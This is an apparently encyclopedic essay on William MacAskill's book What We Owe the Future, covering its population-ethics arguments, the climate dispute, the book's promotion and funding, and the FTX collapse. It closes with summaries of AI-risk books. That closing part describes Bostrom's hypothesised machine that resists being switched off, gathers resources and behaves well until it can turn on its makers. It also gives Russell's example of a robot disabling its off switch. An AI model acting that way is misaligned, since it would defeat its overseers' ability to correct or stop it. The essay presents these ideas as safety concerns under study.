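William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, two years after Ord's *The Precipice*. He meant the two books to complement each other. Ord had mainly asked how humanity might lose its future, and MacAskill asked what else people alive now could do to improve it and why they should try. Philosophers objected most to his view that adding happy people makes the world better, while climate scientists objected to his guess about farming on a much hotter planet.

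### The three premises

MacAskill argues from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and people today can improve future people's lives. He considers these premises simple and not very controversial, but thinks taking them seriously would amount to a moral revolution.

MacAskill supports his claim that future people count morally with an example borrowed from Parfit. A hiker drops some glass on a path, and a child later cuts herself on it. MacAskill argues that the injury matters just as much whether it happens next week or in a hundred years.

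The second premise rests on arithmetic like Bostrom's. If the population stayed at its present size for another 500 million years, 50 quadrillion more people would live. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2022), a long essay on a popular blog, reports that MacAskill tried to convey this number by filling five pages with human figures, each standing for ten billion people, and admitted that he would have needed 20,000 pages to finish.

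The philosopher Michael Plant enjoyed the book but thought its argument was invalid. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) replaces the future people in MacAskill's argument with philosophers. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would conclude that helping them is a key moral priority. The analogy is a little unfair, because there will never be 50 quadrillion philosophers, but Plant is right that a large number isn't enough. MacAskill would also have to show how much good people can do for the future compared with, say, fighting poverty, and he doesn't attempt to.

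Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who reviewed the book for *Boston Review* in *The New Moral Mathematics*, showed what such numbers can imply even when the future population is much smaller. If the future will contain eight trillion people, someone who only adds up wellbeing should still prefer a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction to saving a million people today. Setiya grants that effective altruists need not go this far, since they can respect people's rights and still use the arithmetic to guide their charitable giving.

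MacAskill says he isn't asking anyone to sacrifice the present for the future. Alexander thought this was good public relations but would have preferred MacAskill to defend putting future people first, because someone who believes they matter equally has no reason to apologise for it. Reich and Manuali were harsher in *The Long Long Long Run*, where they asked whether a philosopher should weaken an argument's logic to make it more palatable to the public.

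### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill judges a change to the long-term future by multiplying three things:

- **Significance** is how much better or worse the world is, on average, while the change lasts.
- **Persistence** is how long the change lasts.
- **Contingency** is how far the change depended on somebody's action, and for how long the world would have gone without it otherwise.

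His main example is the abolition of slavery. Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker, was among the first to campaign against slavery. Lay helped persuade other Quakers, who then persuaded many people in Britain and America. The change was plainly significant, and it has persisted so far. It is harder to establish whether it was contingent, and historians disagree. Some think industrial capitalism would have ended slavery even without the campaigners.

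MacAskill leans towards crediting the campaigners with abolition, mainly because it cost Britain so much. Slavery was very profitable at the time, and the price of sugar rose by about half when it ended. In 1833 the government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Between 1807 and 1867, Britain spent almost 2% of its national income each year on suppressing other countries' slave trade.

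These costs are good evidence that Britain was not simply following its economic interests, but much weaker evidence that slavery would still be widespread today without Lay and his successors. Alexander accepts that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner but doubts that they ended it for all time. Plant points out that in other movements, such as those for women's and animal rights, many people had similar ideas around the same time.

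The difference is enormous on MacAskill's own test. If the end of slavery lasts a million years and nobody else would ever have ended it, the abolitionists deserve credit for all of that time. If others would have ended it 300 years later, which Plant considers a generous guess, they deserve credit for only those 300 years, or 0.03% as much. That would still be a great achievement, but it wouldn't show that anyone can shape the next million years.

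### Lock-in, collapse and stagnation

MacAskill thinks that people today may have more influence than the abolitionists did, because today's values might become permanent, which he calls value lock-in. A society's values are sometimes easy to change for a period, then hard to change for much longer. The delegates who wrote the American constitution could have altered it with one good speech, but amending it now is extremely hard. Artificial intelligence might fix values in place worldwide, for example by giving a dictator perfect surveillance. Prospect highlights another of his reasons, that ideas now spread easily between continents but might not if people scattered across the galaxy.

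MacAskill thinks it is risky to fix values permanently when some of them are probably wrong, so he wants societies to try out different moral ideas and forms of government first. City Journal, in a mostly favourable review, doubted that societies would recognise a moral improvement, since a visitor from the future could demonstrate better technology to us but could not demonstrate better morals in the same way. Plant was suspicious of the book's claim that this is a critical time, because people often believe that they live at a special moment. MacAskill had himself written a paper arguing against the idea that the present is the most influential time in history.

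MacAskill is fairly optimistic about surviving disasters. Even if 99% of people died, he thinks the rest would probably rebuild. He expects they would have seeds from modern crops, which the first farmers lacked. He also cites Hiroshima, which had a limited train service the day after the bomb and power in 30% of its homes within two weeks. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, while survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help.

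MacAskill worries more about whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild industry. The first industrial revolution depended on coal that was easy to reach, and people have burned most of it. Charcoal can replace coal in making steel, as it does in Brazil, but early steam engines were so inefficient that they might never have come into wide use without cheap coal nearby. MacAskill therefore has an unusual reason to stop mining coal, which is to leave some near the surface for any survivors.

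His other worry is technological stagnation. Population growth is slowing, and each person's contribution to progress seems to be shrinking. If technology stopped at today's level, people could still make nuclear and biological weapons but would have poor defences against them, and each extra century would bring another chance of disaster. He put the risk of prolonged stagnation at about one in three, and gave the same odds to a breakdown in international cooperation.

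Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, objects that MacAskill treats these two risks as separate. If they are independent, the chance of both is one in nine. If a breakdown in cooperation would cause stagnation, perhaps through a world war, the chance of both could be as high as one in three. MacAskill does say that a war between great powers would make other disasters more likely, but Schliesser thinks he has no theory of international politics to connect them.

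Stagnation and lock-in are the biggest additions to what Ord had written. Ord ranked the dangers by probability, while MacAskill gave several ways to improve the future without saying which should come first. He also put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1% this century, lower than Ord's one in 30 for the next hundred years. According to Alexander, MacAskill says he played down biological weapons because al-Qaeda had started a weapons programme after reading alarming articles in the Western press.

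### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

How bad extinction would be depends partly on whether it is good to create happy people. MacAskill argues for the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On this view, adding a happy person makes the world better even if nobody else benefits.

The total view has a famous drawback. Suppose that a welfare of 100 is a superb life, zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, and 1 is a life barely worth living. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people at 1 have a total of two trillion, so on the total view the second world is better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion.

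Rejecting the total view is not enough to escape it, because a series of small and reasonable steps leads to the same place. Alexander goes through them with these numbers:

| World | Population | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 billion |
| B | The same 5 billion, plus 5 billion more | 100 for the first group, 80 for the second | 900 billion |
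| C | The same 10 billion | 95 | 950 billion |

World B seems at least as good as A, because it contains the same happy people and some others who are glad to be alive. World C seems better than B, because the same ten billion people are happier on average and all equally well off. Repeating the two steps gives 20 billion people at 90, then 40 billion at 85, and eventually a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

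MacAskill replies that the alternatives are worse. Some philosophers hold that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a threshold, say 10. On that view, adding 100 mildly happy people at a welfare of 5 counts as a loss of 500, while adding ten miserable people at −20 counts as a loss of only 300, so it would be better to create the miserable people. If worlds are instead ranked by average welfare, and everyone alive were in agony at −100, adding more people at −90 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

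MacAskill also suggests that a life just above zero might be better than it sounds, since many people whose lives are worse than that may carry on out of stubbornness or moral conviction. He cites a public statement he signed with 28 other philosophers, which holds that leading to the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant worried that readers would take this for a consensus, when many philosophers still regard the total view as hopeless. MacAskill's own position, which allows for uncertainty about the right theory, includes a low threshold, so it has a mild form of the problem he describes. Plant considers this position practically the same as the total view.

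Alexander was not persuaded by "twenty-nine philosophers". He would refuse the first step away from World A because he can see where the later steps lead. If he had to give a rule, he would say that creating people with bad lives is always wrong, and that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. He admits that this makes it a very small sin for poor people to have children. He also says he would pick another rule if someone proved that this one led to something terrible.

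Most people probably treat such arguments this way, and it is more reasonable than it sounds. When a chain of plausible steps ends somewhere absurd, one of the steps is probably wrong, even if nobody knows which. But if Alexander refuses the argument, he still doesn't know how much to spend on preventing extinction, which was the reason for considering the argument.

### Setiya's objection

Setiya thinks the mistake comes earlier, in the assumption that an extra happy life makes the world better. The opposing view, the intuition of neutrality, is that making people happier is morally good but creating additional happy people is morally neutral. If neutrality is right, most people have no reason to change their answer to Parfit's question about the 99% war and extinction, because the trillions of people who would never exist do not count as a loss.

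MacAskill argues against neutrality using the example of a child with a mild illness. Suppose that having this child is exactly neutral, neither better nor worse than having no child. Having a healthy child would be better than having the child with the illness, so it must be better than neutral. Setiya replies that options can be on a par, with neither better than the other, without being equal. Being a poet and being a philosopher may be on a par, for example, even though a philosopher's pay still matters. In the same way, having either child could be on a par with having none, even though the healthy child would have a better life.

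This answers MacAskill's argument, but it creates a new problem. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, uses an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 3 | 4 | Does not exist |
| A third person joins them | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The three have equal lives | 3 | 3 | 3 |

According to neutrality, the second world is neither better nor worse than the first. The third world is better than the second, since the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. The third world therefore can't be worse than the first. Yet an existing person has a quarter less welfare than in the first world, and the only gain is a new person's existence. Neutrality was supposed to stop new people from making up for harm to existing ones.

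The same reasoning applies to gains. A long and peaceful future contains many extra people, so on this view it may be no better than extinction, even though those already alive would much prefer it. Steele finds this the most disturbing result, although she thinks some version of neutrality might avoid it. Another way to avoid it is to stop ranking whole worlds and ask only what people owe to one another. Many of MacAskill's critics seem to prefer this, but they then need another explanation of why letting humanity die out is wrong.

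Neutrality would also leave some of his programme intact. People who see nothing good in a larger population can still want whoever is alive in 2500 to have a decent climate and government. But Plant points out that a policy that changes the climate also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it will have replaced one set of people with another. MacAskill's third premise is that we can make future people's lives go better, but if Bob exists instead of Angela, the policy hasn't made anyone's life go better. MacAskill can answer that a world with a happier person in it is a better world, but that answer takes him back to the total view or something like it.

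### The climate dispute

MacAskill wrote that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, which he called a "colossal injustice" because poor countries have done the least to cause it. But he found it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse", since rich countries could adapt and farming could move towards the poles. His best guess was that even with 15 degrees of warming, the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most ...".

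In *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2022) asked scientists about the book's section on farming. *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a hostile blog post, reprints two of the answers at length. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at Exeter, called the claim about 15 degrees of warming "complete nonsense", saying that even three degrees would cause major problems for farming. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations at Cambridge, expected ten degrees to displace billions of people and set off many further disasters. He thought it "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because crops could still grow somewhere. *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?* (2023), an online discussion, quotes the climatologist Michael Mann calling the argument "bizarre and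 Panglossian at best".

A reader's comment under Torres's article explains the error more precisely. Crops die at around 45 to 47°C, but temperatures of only 30 to 34°C during flowering can destroy nearly the whole harvest even if the plants survive, a point emphasised in MacAskill's own source.

So the sentence about crops was badly wrong as reassurance. The broader claim is harder to judge because, as MacAskill noted, little research covers warming of more than five degrees. He was also describing an unlikely case in which people burn all the fossil fuel they can recover. Kemp's point about further disasters is a good reply to anyone who thinks collapse is impossible, but MacAskill said only that collapse would not follow "directly".

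Torres also accused longtermists of describing climate change too optimistically. Another reader answered with passages from the sources Torres had cited, including one in which John Halstead called climate change one of the most important problems in the world. *Climate change and longtermism*, a long report Halstead wrote for MacAskill's research, projects that the sea will rise by about 75 centimetres this century on current policies, and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. Longtermists claim that other dangers are more neglected or more likely to do permanent damage, which is compatible with climate change being terrible. Schliesser has a better complaint about their priorities. MacAskill calls the harm to poor countries a colossal injustice, but then goes straight back to the risk of collapse and never asks what rich countries owe them.

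The most serious charge was about MacAskill's honesty. Torres reported that he had never consulted five of the many experts he thanked in the acknowledgements. The book's team replied in the comments that they had asked 106 experts for feedback and had contacted all five. They said that four had given advice, and that the fifth had been too busy and was left in the acknowledgements by mistake. They added that they had told the *Bulletin* this before it published the article. The magazine printed an editor's note with their account but did not withdraw the charge.

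One wrong name in a list of over a hundred looks like carelessness rather than deceit. But a long list of advisers is weak evidence that a book is right. MacAskill had said that his advisers did not necessarily agree with him. One of them, who defended him publicly, had checked the passage on emissions but did not feel qualified to judge the one on crops.

### Complaints about AI

Some people concerned with AI safety thought the book was confused about the danger, and feared it would give the public a false idea of how longtermists think about AI. MacAskill discussed AI mostly as something that might lock in values, and Alexander notes that he did not count a takeover by machines as extinction, since the machines would still be there. MacAskill said in answer to readers' questions after the book came out that he had not been convinced that controlling advanced AI would be extremely hard.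 He expected AI to help with that work, and governments to slow down a technology that frightened people.

Alexander had a different complaint, that nobody needs longtermism to worry about AI. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of world-changing AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such a system might kill people alive now, an argument about the year 30,000 is a roundabout way to get their attention. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that people still need longtermism to rank such risks reliably above other causes. Plant made a point similar to Alexander's in 2023, after the language model GPT-4 came out and advanced AI seemed to him "a very present concern".

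### The newspapers

Most early coverage was favourable, helped by a large publicity campaign. *The Guardian* called the book "a thrilling perspective for humanity". Baggini, in *Save the Children’s Children*, wrote that if MacAskill was right, the wars and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022 would be mere details of history.

The hostile reviewers often objected to MacAskill's outlook more than to his premises. Christine Emba argued in *The Washington Post* that future people are convenient to help because they can't complain or interfere. Barton Swaim of *The Wall Street Journal* was amused that a 35-year-old academic felt able to pronounce on the next million years. Regina Rini, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, found the book "more clever than wise". Kathleen Stock worried in *UnHerd* about a morality that gives people no real excuse for putting their own families first. *The New Republic*'s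 "The Heavy Price of Longtermism" accused MacAskill of wanting faster growth and technological progress even if the downsides were great.

City Journal answered several of these critics. A philosopher's age does not seem to count against an argument, and every political programme depends on some prediction about the future. Emba's point is more interesting, because charities can ask living people whether a project has helped them but can't ask people who don't exist yet. Under this uncertainty, MacAskill advises doing things that look good in many possible futures, keeping options open and learning more. Plant found the advice sensible but hardly revolutionary, since people already had reasons to prevent wars and pandemics.

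### What MacAskill has changed

When the book came out, MacAskill said that while recording the audiobook he had noticed many things he would like to change. His later work focuses far more on AI. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, nearly the opposite of the stagnation he had warned about.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the same year, he argued that longtermists had concentrated too much on survival and too little on how good the future will be if people survive. To see why this might matter, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving civilisation as good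 as possible would raise it to 80%. Plant's doubt about the abolitionists applies here too, since people alive today may not be able to do much about how good a surviving civilisation will be.

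## How was What We Owe the Future promoted, and who paid?

MacAskill and his team began promoting *What We Owe the Future* more than four months before its publication. They first asked effective altruists to pre-order copies, which would help the book onto the bestseller lists. By publication day, MacAskill was appearing widely in the press and on podcasts. Only part of the campaign's funding is on public record. The best-known figure, a $10 million budget, comes from one unnamed source, who described something less definite.

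### Why early orders mattered

The campaign started on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of March 2022. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill (2022) told readers that preordering the book was probably the most useful thing they could do for the launch. He hoped it would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. He wanted journalists to start talking about longtermism, and thought a place on the *New York Times* bestseller list would be a huge help.

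The newspaper counts advance orders as sales in a book's first week. Suppose supporters order 300 copies a week (an invented figure) for the twenty weeks between the announcement and publication. Sales of 300 a week would not get a book near the list, but all 6,000 orders count in the week it comes out.

Early orders also affect how many copies bookshops buy. MacAskill worried that Amazon and Barnes & Noble would see his book as "just another philosophy book", stock very few copies and make no effort to sell them. Booksellers had run out of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after Elon Musk tweeted about it, so people who had just heard of the book couldn't buy it.

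A place on the list seems to raise sales only modestly for most authors. MacAskill cited a 2004 study that found a rise of 57% for first-time authors, but an average of 13 or 14% over a book's first year. He had already published *Doing Good Better*, so the lower figure probably fits his case better. But he also expected the list to bring press invitations, which mattered more for spreading an idea.

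MacAskill's team advised supporters to buy hardbacks rather than e-books, because the hardback bestseller list gets more attention for new titles. It told them that orders from outside the United States would not count towards the American list. It asked anyone who wanted 20 or more copies to contact Forethought, MacAskill's research foundation, and planned to leave large giveaways until after publication. Until then, it considered small orders from individual accounts critical. Small orders also avoid the dagger symbol that the list uses to mark bulk sales. MacAskill also offered video calls to eight people chosen at random from those who had ordered.

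MacAskill asked his fans to order early, as authors often do, and explained his reasons openly. Such orders make a first-week ranking a poor measure of public interest. The people he reached in the spring were mostly effective altruists, many of whom already agreed with him. One hoped to order enough copies for years of Christmas and birthday presents.

### From the forum to the cover of Time

| Date in 2022 | Stage of the campaign |
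|---|---|
| 30 March | MacAskill asks effective altruists to order the book, and the drive continues through April |
| Mid-June | The team's planned date for taking the drive to the general public |
| Early to mid-August | *The New York Times* prints an essay adapted from the book, *The New Yorker* runs a profile of MacAskill, and *Time* puts the subject on its cover |
| 16 August | Basic Books publishes the book in the United States |
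| 1 September | The book comes out in Britain |
| After publication | MacAskill appears on *The Daily Show*, a satirical television programme |

MacAskill had hired Abie Rohrig to run the publicity once the book was written. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), an audio version of his blog, Scott Alexander listed coverage in eight outlets, from *Wired* to the BBC, and interviews with Sam Harris, Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss, Dwarkesh Patel and Tyler Cowen. He recalled an academic telling him that a book is really an excuse for a public relations campaign, and joked that by that standard MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". Alexander attributed the publicity to the effective altruism movement, which he said was rich and well organised and had decided to make longtermism famous.

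MacAskill also appeared on the movement's own 80,000 Hours Podcast. The episode, *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future*, summarizes the book in four short steps and presents the conclusion as close to common sense.

Much of the press was as interested in MacAskill as in his argument. *The New Yorker* promoted its profile of him, by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a newsletter that someone reposted as *What FBI raid could mean for Trump* (2022). The newsletter compares MacAskill's life to a monk's, because he lives on about £26,000 a year and gives away the rest of his income. His frugality was unusual and newsworthy, though it seemed at odds with a campaign that used several publicity firms.

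*The Guardian*'s phrase "thrilling perspective" was typical of the early coverage. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls that summer the "coming out party" for a school of thought that few people outside Silicon Valley and elite universities had noticed. Crary is a philosopher and one of longtermism's fiercest critics, so she had no reason to praise the campaign.

### The grants on record

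Open Philanthropy has supported several popular books on these subjects. It is a grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its own website gives these amounts:

| Book | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Promotion by the Centre for Effective Altruism | $38,350 |
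| *The Precipice* | Copies for people at a conference at Stanford | Up to $24,000 |
| *Human Compatible* | Press Shop, a publicity firm | $17,000 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | A contract with the author, Brian Christian, for promotion | $60,859 |
| *The Long View* | A publicity assistant for Richard Fisher's book | $45,000 |
| *What We Owe the Future* | An essay contest | $80,500 |
| *What We Owe the Future* | Copies for student groups, through an American charity | $75,617 |
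| *What We Owe the Future* | Copies for student groups, through its British counterpart | $37,128 |

The three grants for MacAskill's book come to $193,245, about three times the documented support for Ord's. The whole table comes to about $378,000.

Open Philanthropy mostly tried to reach particular kinds of people. The Centre for Effective Altruism hoped *The Precipice* would inform people inside and outside the movement about longtermism, and Open Philanthropy later paid for copies at an academic conference on existential risk. Open Philanthropy hoped *The Alignment Problem* would interest academics in making AI systems do what people want. It classed both grants for student copies of *What We Owe the Future* as work to enlarge the community that tries to reduce global catastrophic risks. A few dozen students who changed careers would serve that purpose better than thousands of casual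 buyers.

The student grants cannot have paid for the launch. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Support for What We Owe The Future* dates the American one to March 2023, seven months after publication, and Open Philanthropy made the British one at the same time. The contest grant, which went to an organiser named Michael West, included marketing, but it was for the contest and also had to cover prizes, books and judges. So the table doesn't show who paid MacAskill's publicity firms.

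The public record also has gaps. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish its agreements with contractors, though it did publish Christian's. A general grant to one of MacAskill's organisations could also have paid for publicity without the book's title appearing anywhere.

### The $10 million claim

In the same *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that attacked MacAskill on climate change, Torres wrote that the book had a promotional budget of roughly $10 million. In another article, Torres cited a person with direct knowledge of the campaign, who said that MacAskill had hired several publicity firms, one of them for $12,000 a month. The person also said that his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to money from Moskovitz.

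A ceiling is the most that a team might spend, and a team can propose one without adopting it. The *Bulletin* article left out this qualification, and one reader there asked how MacAskill had got $10,000,000 to promote his book. On the effective altruists' forum, someone complained that millions had been spent on promotion, but then could not remember where the figure came from. Another member could find no source for it except Torres.

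A third member calculated that a firm charging $12,000 a month would cost $72,000 for six months, so MacAskill would have needed nearly 140 such firms to spend $10 million. This member suspected that somebody had added an extra zero or two. Four firms at that rate would have cost $288,000, which seems much more plausible for a book launch.

The objection makes $10 million implausible for publicity firms alone, but a campaign can also spend money on free copies and advertising. Giving away 100,000 copies at the American list price of $32, for example, would cost $3.2 million, and there is almost no limit to what a campaign can spend on advertising. The movement's funders could also pay for media on this scale. Longterm Wiki lists Open Philanthropy grants of $2.6 million in December 2021 and $3 million in March 2022 to Kurzgesagt, a studio that makes animated science videos. It is therefore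 quite believable that somebody mentioned $10 million in a meeting, but there is no good evidence that anybody spent it.

Neither MacAskill's team nor Halstead mentioned the budget when they replied to the *Bulletin*. The team used the comments to rebut the charge that MacAskill had invented advisers. Halstead wrote in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* that the article had many faults and that the accusation of misconduct was the most important. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because MacAskill had told forum readers in August that he often thought it best not to engage when a critic was clearly misrepresenting him.

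The total spent on promotion is unknown, as is the share that Basic Books paid. Effective altruists disagreed about whether a large budget would have been a mistake. One thought heavy marketing was reasonable for an author who believed the book was important, but also thought its treatment of AI was confused. Another wondered why anyone would spend so much on it when *The Precipice* was better.

### A definition with wide appeal

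Torres also accused MacAskill of adjusting the idea to make it sell. In 2017 MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" for the view that long-run effects matter most in judging what people do today. Two years later he suggested calling that view "strong longtermism" and using "longtermism" for a milder one. In the definitions that the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* takes from his book, the milder view is that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and the stronger view is that it is *the* key moral priority.

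MacAskill gave his reasons in a public forum post. He guessed that most people, including politicians and business leaders, would find the milder view attractive, whereas even supporters of the stronger view thought it unintuitive. He thought longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted on that. He also noted that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important without saying that it always comes first. The movements he thought of that did make such a claim were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to copy.

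Torres concluded that MacAskill chose the milder definition of longtermism "essentially, for marketing reasons", and pointed out that MacAskill considered the stronger view "probably right". In *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) called the milder version a "gateway drug" to the stronger one, a phrase borrowed from Alexander Zaitchik of *The New Republic*.

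Torres is right that popularity influenced the choice. In the discussion under his post, MacAskill said he would be most tempted to weaken the definition further if that would win over many more people. But he also wanted to avoid the confusion that a vague word can cause. He had watched people mistake effective altruism for utilitarianism and wished he had defined it sooner.

It is harder to show that he deceived anyone. The book argues for the milder claim, which a reader can accept without agreeing that the far future should take priority over fighting malaria. He had also defended the stronger claim in an academic paper with Hilary Greaves. But a general reader was unlikely to come across that paper, and might be surprised to learn that he sympathized with a claim much stronger than the book's.

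Torres has a stronger case about what MacAskill left out. MacAskill and Greaves had estimated that the Milky Way could hold 10<sup>45</sup> digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. That is vastly more than the 50 quadrillion future people in one of the book's examples, so it makes the case for longtermism look far stronger to anyone who accepts the method. Yet according to Torres, the book mentions digital minds only as possible workers who could keep research going. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill said that he had wanted to discuss the topic but ran out of space. Torres suspected that he was afraid of sounding strange. The book spends five pages on small figures representing people, so it probably had room for a page on digital minds, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

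*Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), a discussion paper from the University of Antwerp, examines how the movement presents itself to outsiders. It starts from the public misunderstanding of effective altruism that MacAskill's book had revealed.

### The collapse of FTX

The campaign had made MacAskill the public face of longtermism, which made him uneasy. On publication day, a forum reader asked whether he spoke for the movement or only for himself. He answered that he had struggled with the question and that the problem would probably get worse after the magazine profiles. The problem became very serious less than three months later because of his ties to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

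MacAskill and Bankman-Fried had known each other since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their lunch together changed the course of Bankman-Fried's life, according to a *Vox* article quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022). MacAskill advised him to try "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried later founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became one of the movement's biggest funders.

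By 2022 MacAskill was helping to advise on where some of that money went, as part of the team at the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried had set up to support longtermist projects. According to Crary, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised. It committed roughly $7 million more to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other organisations linked to him. These were commitments to institutions, and they do not show that FTX paid for the book's promotion.

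MacAskill also vouched for Bankman-Fried privately. In March 2022, the month he announced the book, he texted Elon Musk, who was thinking of buying Twitter. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, reports that he suggested his "collaborator" Bankman-Fried as a possible partner in the purchase.

FTX declared bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The lawyer who took over the company told Congress he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls", according to Just World News' *The Egregious Arrogance of Sam Bankman-Fried (& his ilk)*. Bankman-Fried had used his customers' money without their permission, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

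Coverage of longtermism changed almost immediately. In August, journalists had introduced it through a frugal philosopher and his hopeful book. Vice's *OK WTF Is Longtermism* described it in its headline as a tech-elite ideology that had led to FTX's collapse. Philosophers on Daily Nous asked whether the affair held lessons for moral philosophy and for colleagues who write for the public. Torres was unsure whether the movement could recover, while Crary thought it still had the money to repair its reputation.

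*Vice*'s headline goes beyond the evidence. Bankman-Fried had told *The New Yorker* that he was never interested in helping the global poor and was fully committed to longtermism. Torres argued that someone who expects trillions of happy people in the future may excuse almost any harm that helps bring them about, and that Bankman-Fried might have excused a little fraud in this way. That is possible, and a doctrine with such high stakes needs firm limits on what its followers may do. But Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, notes that Bankman-Fried also spent enormous sums on luxuries while professing modesty. Concern for the distant future doesn't explain that spending, and people with no interest in philosophy also commit fraud.

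MacAskill left the Future Fund as FTX collapsed. He wrote on Twitter that if the company had deceived people and misused their money, he was outraged, and that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that the ends justify the means. He then stopped posting there. He discussed the affair with Sam Harris in the Making Sense episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024), released a few days after a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. They talked about earning to give, how the collapse had affected MacAskill personally, and whether focusing on long-term outcomes creates its own problems.

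## How did books warning about AI find a mass readership?

MacAskill's launch relied on a movement that ordered copies early and had its own publicists. Books about the dangers of AI found readers in more varied ways. Famous admirers drew attention to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), while Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) relied on his standing among AI researchers. An institute campaigned for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

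### Superintelligence and its famous readers

Bostrom argues that a machine as good as people at designing AI could improve itself, perhaps very quickly. He also argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. It might also behave well while it was weak, then act against its makers once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom concludes that people need to learn how to control such a machine before anyone builds one.

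Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014. It was hard to read, full of technical terms and qualifications, and Bostrom warned in the preface that many of his points were "probably wrong". On 2 August, Elon Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bookshops sold out of it after the tweet, which MacAskill remembered when he planned his own launch. The book reached number 17 on *The New York Times*' monthly list of science bestsellers for August. Bill Gates recommended it on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum, a conference in China.

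Far more people must have seen Musk's tweet than opened the book, and the tweet left out Bostrom's caveats. Authors who rely on famous readers to publicize their books can't control which parts of the argument those readers repeat.

### Russell and the off switch

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had written the standard university textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, so critics could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. He had some help with publicity, including a small grant from Open Philanthropy, but his reputation probably mattered more. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual radio series.

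In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the danger comes from giving machines fixed objectives. King Midas had a similar problem when he got exactly what he asked for, and everything he touched turned to gold. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody turns it off. Russell would instead build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

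An invented example shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan whenever it is bad, the average rises to 7, so the robot gains by not disabling its off switch. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by letting the owner decide. The calculation assumes that the owner can recognise a bad plan, which is doubtful if the robot is much cleverer than its owner.

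### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that Yudkowsky first meant to build a superintelligence and only later tried to prevent one. Soares is MIRI's president.

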